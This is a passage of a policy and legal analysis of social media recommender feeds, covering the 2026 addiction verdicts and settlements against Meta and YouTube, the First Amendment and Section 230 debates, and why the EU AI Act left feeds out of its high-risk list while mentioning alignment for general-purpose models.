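The $6 million award consisted of $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta was responsible for 70% of the compensation, or $2.1 million, and YouTube for the other $900,000. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports the same split for the punitive damages, so Meta's total is $4.2 million and YouTube's is $1.8 million.

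Meta responded that teen mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app." Jurors could agree that it is complex and still find against Meta, because in California a substantial factor has to contribute more than trivially to the harm but doesn't have to be the only or main cause.

A verdict about one person does not measure an average effect. In the earlier sleep disorder example, the feed caused about 9% of cases. A patient who had only that statistic would lose a civil case, because she would have to show that the feed more likely than not caused her disorder. A patient who slept well before she got the app, and again during a month without it, might win, but her victory wouldn't show how many cases the feed caused each year.

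K.G.M. was also not a typical user. The court picked her lawsuit as a test case from a large group filed by people who say social media harmed them. Critics of the verdict point to research on wider populations. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that experts reject the idea of social media addiction that the case relied on. Scientific American's report on Meta's later settlement notes evidence that moderate users have higher well-being than people who don't use social media.

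This evidence is a good reason not to treat the verdict as proof that Instagram harms most teenagers. It is a weaker reason to think the jury was wrong about K.G.M., because a product can injure some people even if it is harmless or pleasant for most. Happier teenagers may also be more likely to use social media moderately, which would skew the comparison with non-users.

On 9 June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to set aside the verdict or order a new trial. Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and YouTube followed within days (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

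### What the verdict decided about ranking

The jury did not say which features were negligent, because the verdict form had no question about it. Hollingsworth LLP, a law firm, lists algorithmic amplification among the features K.G.M.'s lawyers attacked, along with infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications. Some jurors may have blamed the ranking and others the notifications. The verdict would have been the same even if all ten had blamed autoplay and found no fault with the recommender.

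The plaintiffs also had a legal reason to emphasize features other than ranking. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for what users post. In a November 2025 ruling, Kuhl therefore separated features related to publishing content, which Section 230 might protect, from others such as the timing of notifications, according to the Cobb County Courier. At trial, the jury was instructed not to consider content, Insurance Journal (2026) reports.

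Separating design from content is fairly easy for autoplay, which starts the next video regardless of what it shows. It is much harder for a recommender, because its function is to choose content. If Instagram kept showing a girl posts about thinness, both the ranking and the posts contributed to the harm.

Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) objects that the lawyers had relabeled editorial decisions about other people's posts as "product design defects". The objection has some merit, since infinite scroll wouldn't hold users' attention if every video were dull. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes Kuhl's answer that YouTube's design could drive up engagement "to the point of creating addiction", regardless of which videos K.G.M. watched. This comes close to criticizing the objective of maximizing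 engagement, but she was explaining why the evidence supported the verdict and did not rule that ranking by engagement is negligent.

### New Mexico, the states and the settlements

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer-protection law. Jurors found that Meta had misled people about how safe its platforms were and had enabled child sexual exploitation, as Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed* reports.

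One of New Mexico's allegations was about a recommender. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *What jury verdicts against Meta and YouTube mean for tech companies' accountability*, the state alleged that Instagram's algorithms had suggested would-be abusers' accounts to children. A system that predicts which accounts people will connect with could do this without anyone intending it. Still, this concerns suggested contacts more than the ranking of a feed, and the verdict covered Meta's conduct more broadly. (In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay a $25 billion penalty in another case, which concerned its statements on privacy and hate speech.)

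The states' joint case against Meta was larger but ended without a verdict. The states accused the company of deceiving the public, treating young users unfairly and illegally collecting data on children under 13. The trial began in federal court on 18 August 2026, and the two sides settled eight days later. Meta denied wrongdoing.

Meta must pay $12.19 billion over ten years. The total rises to $17.1 billion only if other platforms agree to similar safety terms and payments, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). The judge approved the agreement the same day, and Meta has six months to make the product changes, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

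The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main changes for users under 18:

- a limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift
- a block between midnight and 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift
- no notifications at night or during school hours by default
- no counts of likes or reactions
- the option of a feed that isn't personalized

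The two-hour daily limit would fall to one hour if other platforms agreed to similar terms. The two-hour limit may affect only heavier users, because teenagers in TikTok's own test of a screen-time prompt used the app for an average of less than 110 minutes a day. Instagram's figures may differ, and averages don't show the teenagers who scroll for five hours.

The change to the recommender is optional. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) explains that teenagers can choose a chronological feed and parents can require one. Otherwise, Meta can keep ranking posts by predicted engagement, and a teenager who keeps the personalized feed could spend both permitted hours on it. However, the settlement appoints an independent auditor with broad access to information, who might learn more about the ranking than any jury has.

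In the next Los Angeles test case, YouTube, TikTok and Snap settled, and the plaintiff, a Florida teenager, dropped his claims against Meta days before the July trial (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*). In a later trial of two teenagers' claims, Meta settled with the second teenager after jury selection had begun (Claims Journal, 2026, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*). Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November (Reuters, 2026, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*).

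All four companies had also settled the first federal case brought by a school district. The next one, from Tucson, is due in January 2027, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies. Thousands of lawsuits remain. A company may settle because it expects to lose or because a trial would be expensive and embarrassing, so these settlements provide little evidence about causation.

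### Whether ranking a feed is speech

The main legal objection to regulating feeds is that the First Amendment protects choosing and ordering posts, much as it protects a newspaper's choice of articles. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, says SB 976 takes over the role of parents and gives the government more power over how people share lawful speech online. It also objects that age checks would force adults as well as minors to hand over sensitive data.

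The US Supreme Court decided the leading case, *Moody v. NetChoice*, in July 2024. Texas and Florida had limited how platforms could remove or demote posts. Writing for the majority, Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that a platform makes expressive choices when it applies its own content standards to compile a feed such as Facebook's. A state may not override those choices to get the mix of opinions it prefers. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered.

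In a footnote, Kagan left open the question of algorithms that "respond solely to how users act online", without regard to independent content standards, which are the kind most relevant here. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, also questioned whether using an algorithm counts as expression if it just shows each user what it predicts they will like.

Real feeds mix predictions about users with the company's own choices. X scores posts by predicting what users will do, but the company chose the weights and also filters posts. Meta similarly argues in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) that its feeds combine moderation policies and algorithms that its employees create. If this mix makes a feed protected speech, a platform could probably protect almost any engagement ranking by adding content rules to it. Otherwise, courts will have to decide how much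 of a ranking reflects editorial judgment.

In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Nelson, 2025), the Ninth Circuit reasoned that whether an algorithm is expressive depends on facts that differ between platforms, so NetChoice couldn't obtain a ruling for all its members at once. This explains why Meta sued separately. The court therefore did not decide that personalized feeds are unprotected by the First Amendment.

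The court required SB 976's rule on private accounts only to serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary, and the rule passed. Because the rule on like counts controlled what information platforms could display, the court applied a stricter test, which it failed. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit also lifted large parts of an order blocking another California law, which governs how platforms use minors' data, as Bloomberg Law's *NetChoice’s Internet Law Win Hits Roadblock* (2026) reports.

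Defenders of the feed laws can reply to the charge of censorship that minors remain free to search for, follow and read any post, and that the laws restrict only what a platform selects for them using their data. This reply is good but incomplete. With billions of posts available, ranking largely determines which ones anyone sees, so limiting it affects whose speech reaches teenagers.

Defending ranking as speech also carries a risk for the companies. If recommendations are a platform's own speech, Section 230 may not protect them, because it covers what other people post. A federal appeals court accepted this argument in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a lawsuit over a 10-year-old who died after TikTok recommended a video of a choking challenge. Another appeals court held in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025) that Section 230 did protect Facebook's ranking of racist content. In August 2026 Meta asked the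 Supreme Court to review a Nevada case in which it had raised both the speech and Section 230 defenses, as its *Appendix to Petition* (2026) shows.

### Age, data, time or objective

The table compares the laws and cases by the problem each one addresses and by whether a company could comply and still rank posts by predicted viewing time.

| Law or case | What it treats as the problem | What the company must do | Could it still rank by predicted viewing time? |
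|---|---|---|---|
| New York, SAFE for Kids Act | Use of minors' personal data to rank posts | Get parental consent for personalized feeds and night notifications | Yes, for adults, with consent, or without personal data |
| California, SB 976 | Use of minors' personal data to rank posts | Get parental consent for personalized feeds; make accounts private by default | Yes, on the same conditions |
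| UK, Online Safety Act | Harmful content reaching children | Keep such content out of children's feeds or demote it | Yes, for other content |
| Los Angeles verdict | Negligent design and lack of warnings | Pay $6 million | Yes, the jury ordered no changes |
| New Mexico verdict | Misleading claims about safety, and child exploitation | Pay $375 million | Not at issue |
| Meta's settlement with the states | Compulsive use by minors, and deception | Limit time, block night use, offer a non-personalized feed | Yes, within the limits |

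Nearly all of these laws take the user's age into account. Legislators have good reasons to start with children, who are worse at judging when to stop and can't consent to many other things either. But predicting viewing time doesn't become safer when a user turns 18. The EU's DSA, by contrast, requires the largest platforms to consider adults' well-being too.

Time limits are the easiest to enforce, and they work even if nobody understands the recommender. But they restrict time a teenager values as much as time she regrets.

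None of these laws and cases requires a platform to change what its recommender maximizes, which the European Commission asked TikTok to do in November. A platform could comply with New York's law in January 2027 by giving a 15-year-old a feed of accounts she follows, while still ranking a 19-year-old's feed by how long he is likely to watch.

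## What explains the judgment, and what it shows about policymakers

Three decisions, which may have different explanations, put social media feeds in the EU's lowest risk tier. The Commission left them off its high-risk list in 2021, negotiators deleted Parliament's entry on them from that list in 2023, and the Commission then described recommenders in general as posing "minimal or no risk".

The press releases and negotiating notes contain no reason for any of these decisions, so every explanation is an inference. The table lists six explanations and, for each, what documents from the time should contain if it is right.

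| Explanation | What we should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Officials pictured shop suggestions | Examples from shopping, and no discussion of social feeds |
| The AI Act copied product-safety law | Product-safety concepts, and a list of uses that end in a decision about one person |
| Legislators thought the DSA covered feeds | References to the DSA, and similar treatment of other entries that overlapped with existing law |
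| Industry opposed the entry | Specific objections before the deletion, and heavy lobbying on the point |
| Parliament traded the entry away | A concession in return, or signs that Parliament cared more about other things |
| The evidence was too weak | Somebody weighing studies of feeds and finding them insufficient |

### Shop suggestions or social feeds

Officials elsewhere were certainly thinking of online shops. Singapore's regulators imagined one selling food when they rated a recommender's harm as low in severity, and Germany's network regulator groups product suggestions with spam filters. The Commission's press release of December 2023 doesn't specify a kind of recommender, so the Commission may well have been thinking of shops too.

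The Commission may have encouraged this by drawing the Act's tiers as a pyramid, which *Tools for Navigating the EU AI Act* interprets as showing both how critical systems are and how many there are at each level. By that count, the typical recommender is harmless. Suppose that out of 1,000 recommenders, 990 suggest products or articles on ordinary websites and ten run social feeds. The feeds are only 1% of the systems, but they could account for nine-tenths of the time people spend with recommendations.

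This could explain the press release but not the deletion, because the deleted row concerned posts on very large social media platforms, and nobody could have mistaken it for a rule about shops. The explanation doesn't fit the original list well either, since the Commission had proposed the DSA, with its rules for large platforms' recommenders, only four months earlier.

### A law modeled on product safety

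EU product-safety law follows a common template called the New Legislative Framework. Under it, a manufacturer checks a product against set requirements before selling it, keeps a technical file and answers to inspectors afterwards. The AI Act works in much the same way, and its negotiators knew this. One recital in the Council's draft refers to the Act's "New Legislative Framework approach", as shown in a paper by the marketing federation FEDMA comparing the European Parliament's and Council's texts.

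A feed is awkward to regulate like a toy or a machine because its ranking weights may change every month and any harm builds up over thousands of recommendations. Officials who started with toys and machinery, then added decisions about jobs and loans, could easily have left feeds out without judging them safe. This explanation fits the 2021 list fairly well.

This explanation fits the deletion badly, because the elections entry survived, and AI that tries to influence voters doesn't grant or deny anyone anything. The list also includes software that helps run water supplies or road traffic. Parliament had also added feeds to the list without changing the Act's basic design. MediaLaws' *Recalibrating Platforms’ AI Systems*, which discusses the proposed Act, points out that the Commission could add platforms' content systems to the list later, and suggests that their role in public debate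 might justify it.

The Commission had also heard the objection that a list of uses can miss small harms to many people. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, told the Commission that an AI application could do negligible harm to each individual but significant harm to society. Its example was a marketing application that influences how people vote, similar to the elections entry Parliament later added. In *Regulating high-reach AI*, Söderlund, Engström and colleagues (2024) proposed a separate category for AI whose widespread use may create significant risks, with the recommenders of dominant social media platforms as a prominent example.

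### Another law for the same platforms

Documents from the time support overlap with the DSA more strongly than any other explanation for leaving feeds out. Parliament tried to address the overlap in its recital, two trade associations raised it during the negotiations, and the final Act has a recital on it. Lawyers were already treating the DSA as the law on feeds. Verfassungsblog's *Action Recommended* (2023), published in February before Parliament's committees had voted, explained how the DSA would affect recommendations on Instagram, TikTok and YouTube.

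Overlap alone doesn't explain why negotiators removed the recommender entry, because they kept the elections entry, which drew the same objection. DOT Europe's open letter objected to both in one sentence, arguing that the DSA already covered feeds and that upcoming rules on political advertising would cover systems used to influence elections. The overlaps weren't equal, since the DSA was in force and applied to exactly the platforms Parliament had named, while the advertising rules were unfinished. This may be why negotiators treated the two entries differently, but the negotiating notes don't confirm it.

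The argument was also weaker in 2023 than DOT Europe made it sound. When DOT Europe wrote in October that the DSA "adequately regulates" these recommenders, the relevant duties had applied for about two months and the first yearly audits were still to come, so nobody could have known whether the regulation was adequate. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, had made a more careful argument in July. Its position paper, *Towards a balanced and future-proof AI Act* (2023), objected to adding new duties before the Commission had been able to enforce the existing ones.

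Under both versions, somebody should regulate feeds. An official persuaded by either would have had reason to delete the entry, but not to describe recommenders as posing minimal or no risk.

### What the industry asked for

CCIA Europe also argued that the entry was wrong on its merits. It wrote that recommenders for user-generated content are "merely used to provide users with a personalised experience" and pose no significant risk "per se". It warned that overlapping duties would slow the deployment of systems that platforms need to offer age-appropriate material and prevent malicious activity.

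The safety argument is the best of these. Platforms can use a ranking model to demote videos as well as promote them, and a platform that spots a dangerous challenge shouldn't have to finish a new assessment before it acts. The Act reduces this problem because it doesn't require a new assessment for changes that the provider of a learning system planned and documented in the first one.

The claim about risk "per se" doesn't really address Parliament's text. Parliament listed only the recommenders of the largest social platforms, and even those would have been high-risk only if they posed a significant risk of harm, a condition Deloitte described as important. A company that considered its feed harmless could have notified the authorities, who would have had three months to object.

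Platforms had largely lost that option by September. Under the draft that the Council of the European Union circulated that month, any listed system that profiled people would automatically count as a significant risk. Personalized feeds profile their users, so the platforms could no longer have argued that theirs were harmless. The rule made the entry more burdensome without changing its wording. DOT Europe's remark about recommenders comes in a paragraph objecting to this rule, so the platforms had probably noticed the change. It may also have made member states more reluctant, but that is a guess.

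Companies had many chances to make their case. *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 277 meetings on AI that members of Parliament registered in 2023 up to mid-October, 185 of them with companies and trade associations. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings, 84 with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), by the same organization, alleges that large technology companies had also influenced the first draft, partly through an expert group.

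But much of the known lobbying concerned foundation models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. Google, Microsoft and Meta all objected to disclosing the copyrighted material in their training data. Meta sent member states a 134-page table that copied the negotiators' format, with "Meta's suggestion" in place of the draft agreement. In late September, around 15 associations, including CCIA, asked negotiators not to impose strict requirements on general-purpose systems, according to Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* (2023).

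Recommenders got much less attention. Lewiatan's *EU AI Act*, a set of recommendations from Polish employers, gives detailed advice on foundation models and hiring software but doesn't mention recommenders. FEDMA noted Parliament's entry for recommenders on the high-risk list and asked only that negotiators keep marketing software off it. DOT Europe's letter makes six demands and covers recommenders in half a sentence.

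Industry opposed the entry on feeds and got the result it wanted, but the entry was a side issue for companies. They fought much harder against the rules for foundation models and still had to accept some, so it is unlikely that pressure alone removed the entry. The evidence is incomplete, because members of Parliament don't have to disclose what lobbyists tell them. If Meta's table contained an objection to the entry, the case for industry influence would be considerably stronger.

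A campaign focused on feeds would probably have left more traces. The Brussels Times' *US tech giants pressuring EU to keep us addicted to social media* describes a later Corporate Europe Observatory report, which alleges that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap fought to block or weaken measures against addictive algorithms. Companies evidently lobby hard on this subject when it is the main item in a proposal, but in 2023 it was one of a great many items.

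### A crowded negotiation

The Presidency sometimes told ambassadors when negotiators had exchanged one concession for another. In January 2024, for example, the Council of the European Union explained in a summary that it had kept an emergency exemption for the police by restoring Commission checks that member states had earlier deleted. The summary mentions no exchange involving recommenders, so there is no direct evidence of one.

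Parliament more likely let the entry go because it cared more about other things. Negotiators held at least 20 technical meetings between the July trilogue and 24 November, and could have dropped the entry at any of the later ones. The final round covered 21 unresolved issues in 36 hours, according to Social Europe's *The AI Act*. Negotiators had probably dropped the entry before then, so exhaustion doesn't explain the deletion. But with so much still to settle, Parliament had good reason to give up its less important demands early.

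Campaigners seem to have had other priorities too. CDT, a civil-liberties group, credits pressure from civil society for Parliament's longer high-risk list. The proposed bans it describes cover facial recognition databases, predictive policing and emotion recognition. Social Europe quotes 16 organizations' joint statement on state surveillance and policing. If these examples are typical, the entry on feeds had opponents in industry and few active defenders outside Parliament, and Parliament would have lost little by giving it up.

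### Whether the evidence was too weak

If negotiators had rejected the entry for lack of evidence, someone would probably have discussed the evidence. The Presidency did not discuss it in its summaries. CCIA Europe cited no study when it asserted that feeds pose no significant risk. Parliament cited none in its recital either, though recitals rarely cite studies.

The weakness of the evidence is a better defense of the outcome than an explanation for it. The null result from Facebook's chronological-feed experiment and the reassuring study of YouTube's far-right viewers were already public by the time of the final deal. Both undercut Parliament's argument about public opinion, but neither would have done much to rebut an argument about Facebook's ranking weights.

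Lawmakers didn't demand strong evidence for other uses of AI. They listed AI for influencing elections as high-risk without waiting for proof that it had changed an election result. Parliament's definition of significant risk, which CCIA Europe wanted to keep, also suited feeds quite well. It was based on a harm's intensity, duration and ability to affect many people, along with its severity and probability.

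The most likely account combines several of the six explanations. In 2021 the Commission was already dealing with feeds through the DSA, and they had no obvious place in the AI Act's product-safety model. In 2023 negotiators could cite the DSA as a respectable reason to delete Parliament's entry, and Parliament had more important demands to protect. Someone at the Commission then chose recommenders as a familiar example for a press release, probably without thinking of TikTok. Minutes of the technical meetings in autumn 2023 could easily show that this account of the negotiations is wrong.

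### Why the rules for general-purpose models mention alignment

Elsewhere in the Act, legislators described something close to a misspecified objective. Recital 110, on general-purpose AI models, includes "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that deserve attention. The European Parliament had used related ideas in June 2023, when it voted to require that foundation models have appropriate levels of qualities including "predictability, interpretability, corrigibility". Corrigibility means, roughly, that people can correct a system that is going wrong. Members adopted the entry on feeds in the same vote, but justified it by the platforms' reach.

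Negotiators were also willing to regulate models by their scale. Under the January 2024 text, a model is presumed to carry systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate other models using criteria that include their reach among business users. DOT Europe had complained that criteria like those the DSA uses for very large platforms didn't reflect an AI system's risk. Negotiators adopted a test of scale anyway, which weakens the idea that the entry on feeds failed because it depended on a platform's size.

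Officials may have treated the two differently partly because they could borrow wording about models from an international declaration, and had no comparable declaration on feeds. On 1 November 2023, five weeks before the deal, the EU joined the United States, China and other governments in the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. The declaration contains the same phrase about control and alignment, applied to the most advanced models, and the recital credits "international approaches" with identifying the risk. Officials also had time to borrow the phrase, since they were still working on the recitals in January, according to the Council's note from that month.

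Advocates had also drawn attention to advanced models. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Stuart Russell signed it. In April, Parliament's two lead negotiators and ten colleagues responded with their own letter. They considered parts of the institute's letter alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed serious political attention.

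Russell had been making a similar argument about social feeds since at least 2019, using them as a present-day example of machines that pursue the wrong goal. Judging by the Act's text, legislators took up the warning about advanced models but not the example of feeds. *The EU’s AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods* also made the case about feeds while the Act was still a proposal, arguing that companies treat people's behavior as if it revealed their preferences and asking for rules on experiments that change behavior without informed consent. The argument was available, but we don't know how many negotiators had come across it.

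A more charitable explanation is that the DSA already covered feeds, while no law specifically addressed general-purpose models. Legislators who worried about a chatbot's objective had no other law they could use to address it.

Differences between the problems themselves may matter even more. "Human intent" in the recital most naturally means the intent of the people who build or instruct a model, and the worry is that they will lose control of it. A feed that keeps someone watching until two in the morning has the wrong objective for the viewer, but it may be doing exactly what the company wants. An official could understand alignment and still regard such a feed as a commercial choice, like a supermarket putting sweets beside the till. That view wouldn't excuse overlooking Facebook's 2018 formula, which rewarded posts that Facebook hadn't meant to reward.

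The contrast between models and feeds is also smaller than it first appears. Alignment appears in a recital, which imposes no duties, as one item in a long list of risks that includes weapons and cyberattacks. Legislators named misalignment as a problem in models but didn't write a test for whether a model has the right objective.

### Whether policymakers overlooked the problem

Critics could take this episode as evidence that policymakers overlook misspecified objectives until the harm is visible. Before then, a system with the wrong objective looks successful because people watch more and return more often. Parliament's recital fits this view, because members didn't mention what the platforms' software maximizes, although Facebook's ranking weights were already public. The Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok's addictive design, including its recommender, in February 2026,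 more than two years after the press release.

The dates support the view that policymakers saw the harm and assigned it to another law. Legislators adopted the DSA in 2022, with its recital on "behavioural addictions" and its duty to assess recommenders. On 19 February 2024, ten weeks after the press release, the Commission opened a DSA investigation into whether TikTok's design, including its algorithms, stimulated addiction and created "rabbit hole effects". The Commission as a whole clearly knew about the problem, but the people who wrote the press release may not have talked to the people preparing the investigation.

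The reply is convincing about harm but less so about objectives. The DSA makes platforms disclose their main ranking criteria, so legislators understood that the criteria matter. But its heaviest duties depend on the number of users, as Parliament's entry did. This is a sensible way to limit total harm, but it suggests that legislators were thinking mainly about how many people a feed reaches.

Canada and Brazil don't fit the critics' view very well, because officials in both countries had noticed the problem. Canada's industry department named feedback loops as a danger, and a Brazilian draft made maximizing engagement the test for high risk, though neither proposal became law.

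General-purpose models fit even less well with the idea that policymakers recognized wrong objectives only after visible harm. Policymakers wrote about alignment in these models rather than in feeds, even though newspapers had been reporting on the harms of feeds for years and losing control of a model was still mostly a prediction.

Policymakers may recognize a wrong objective more easily when experts present it as a safety problem and no company profits from it. This would explain why they treated models and feeds differently, but it is a guess made after seeing the results. AI companions would be a fairer test, because a company that trains one to keep people talking has the same reason to defend its objective as a company that ranks videos by viewing time.
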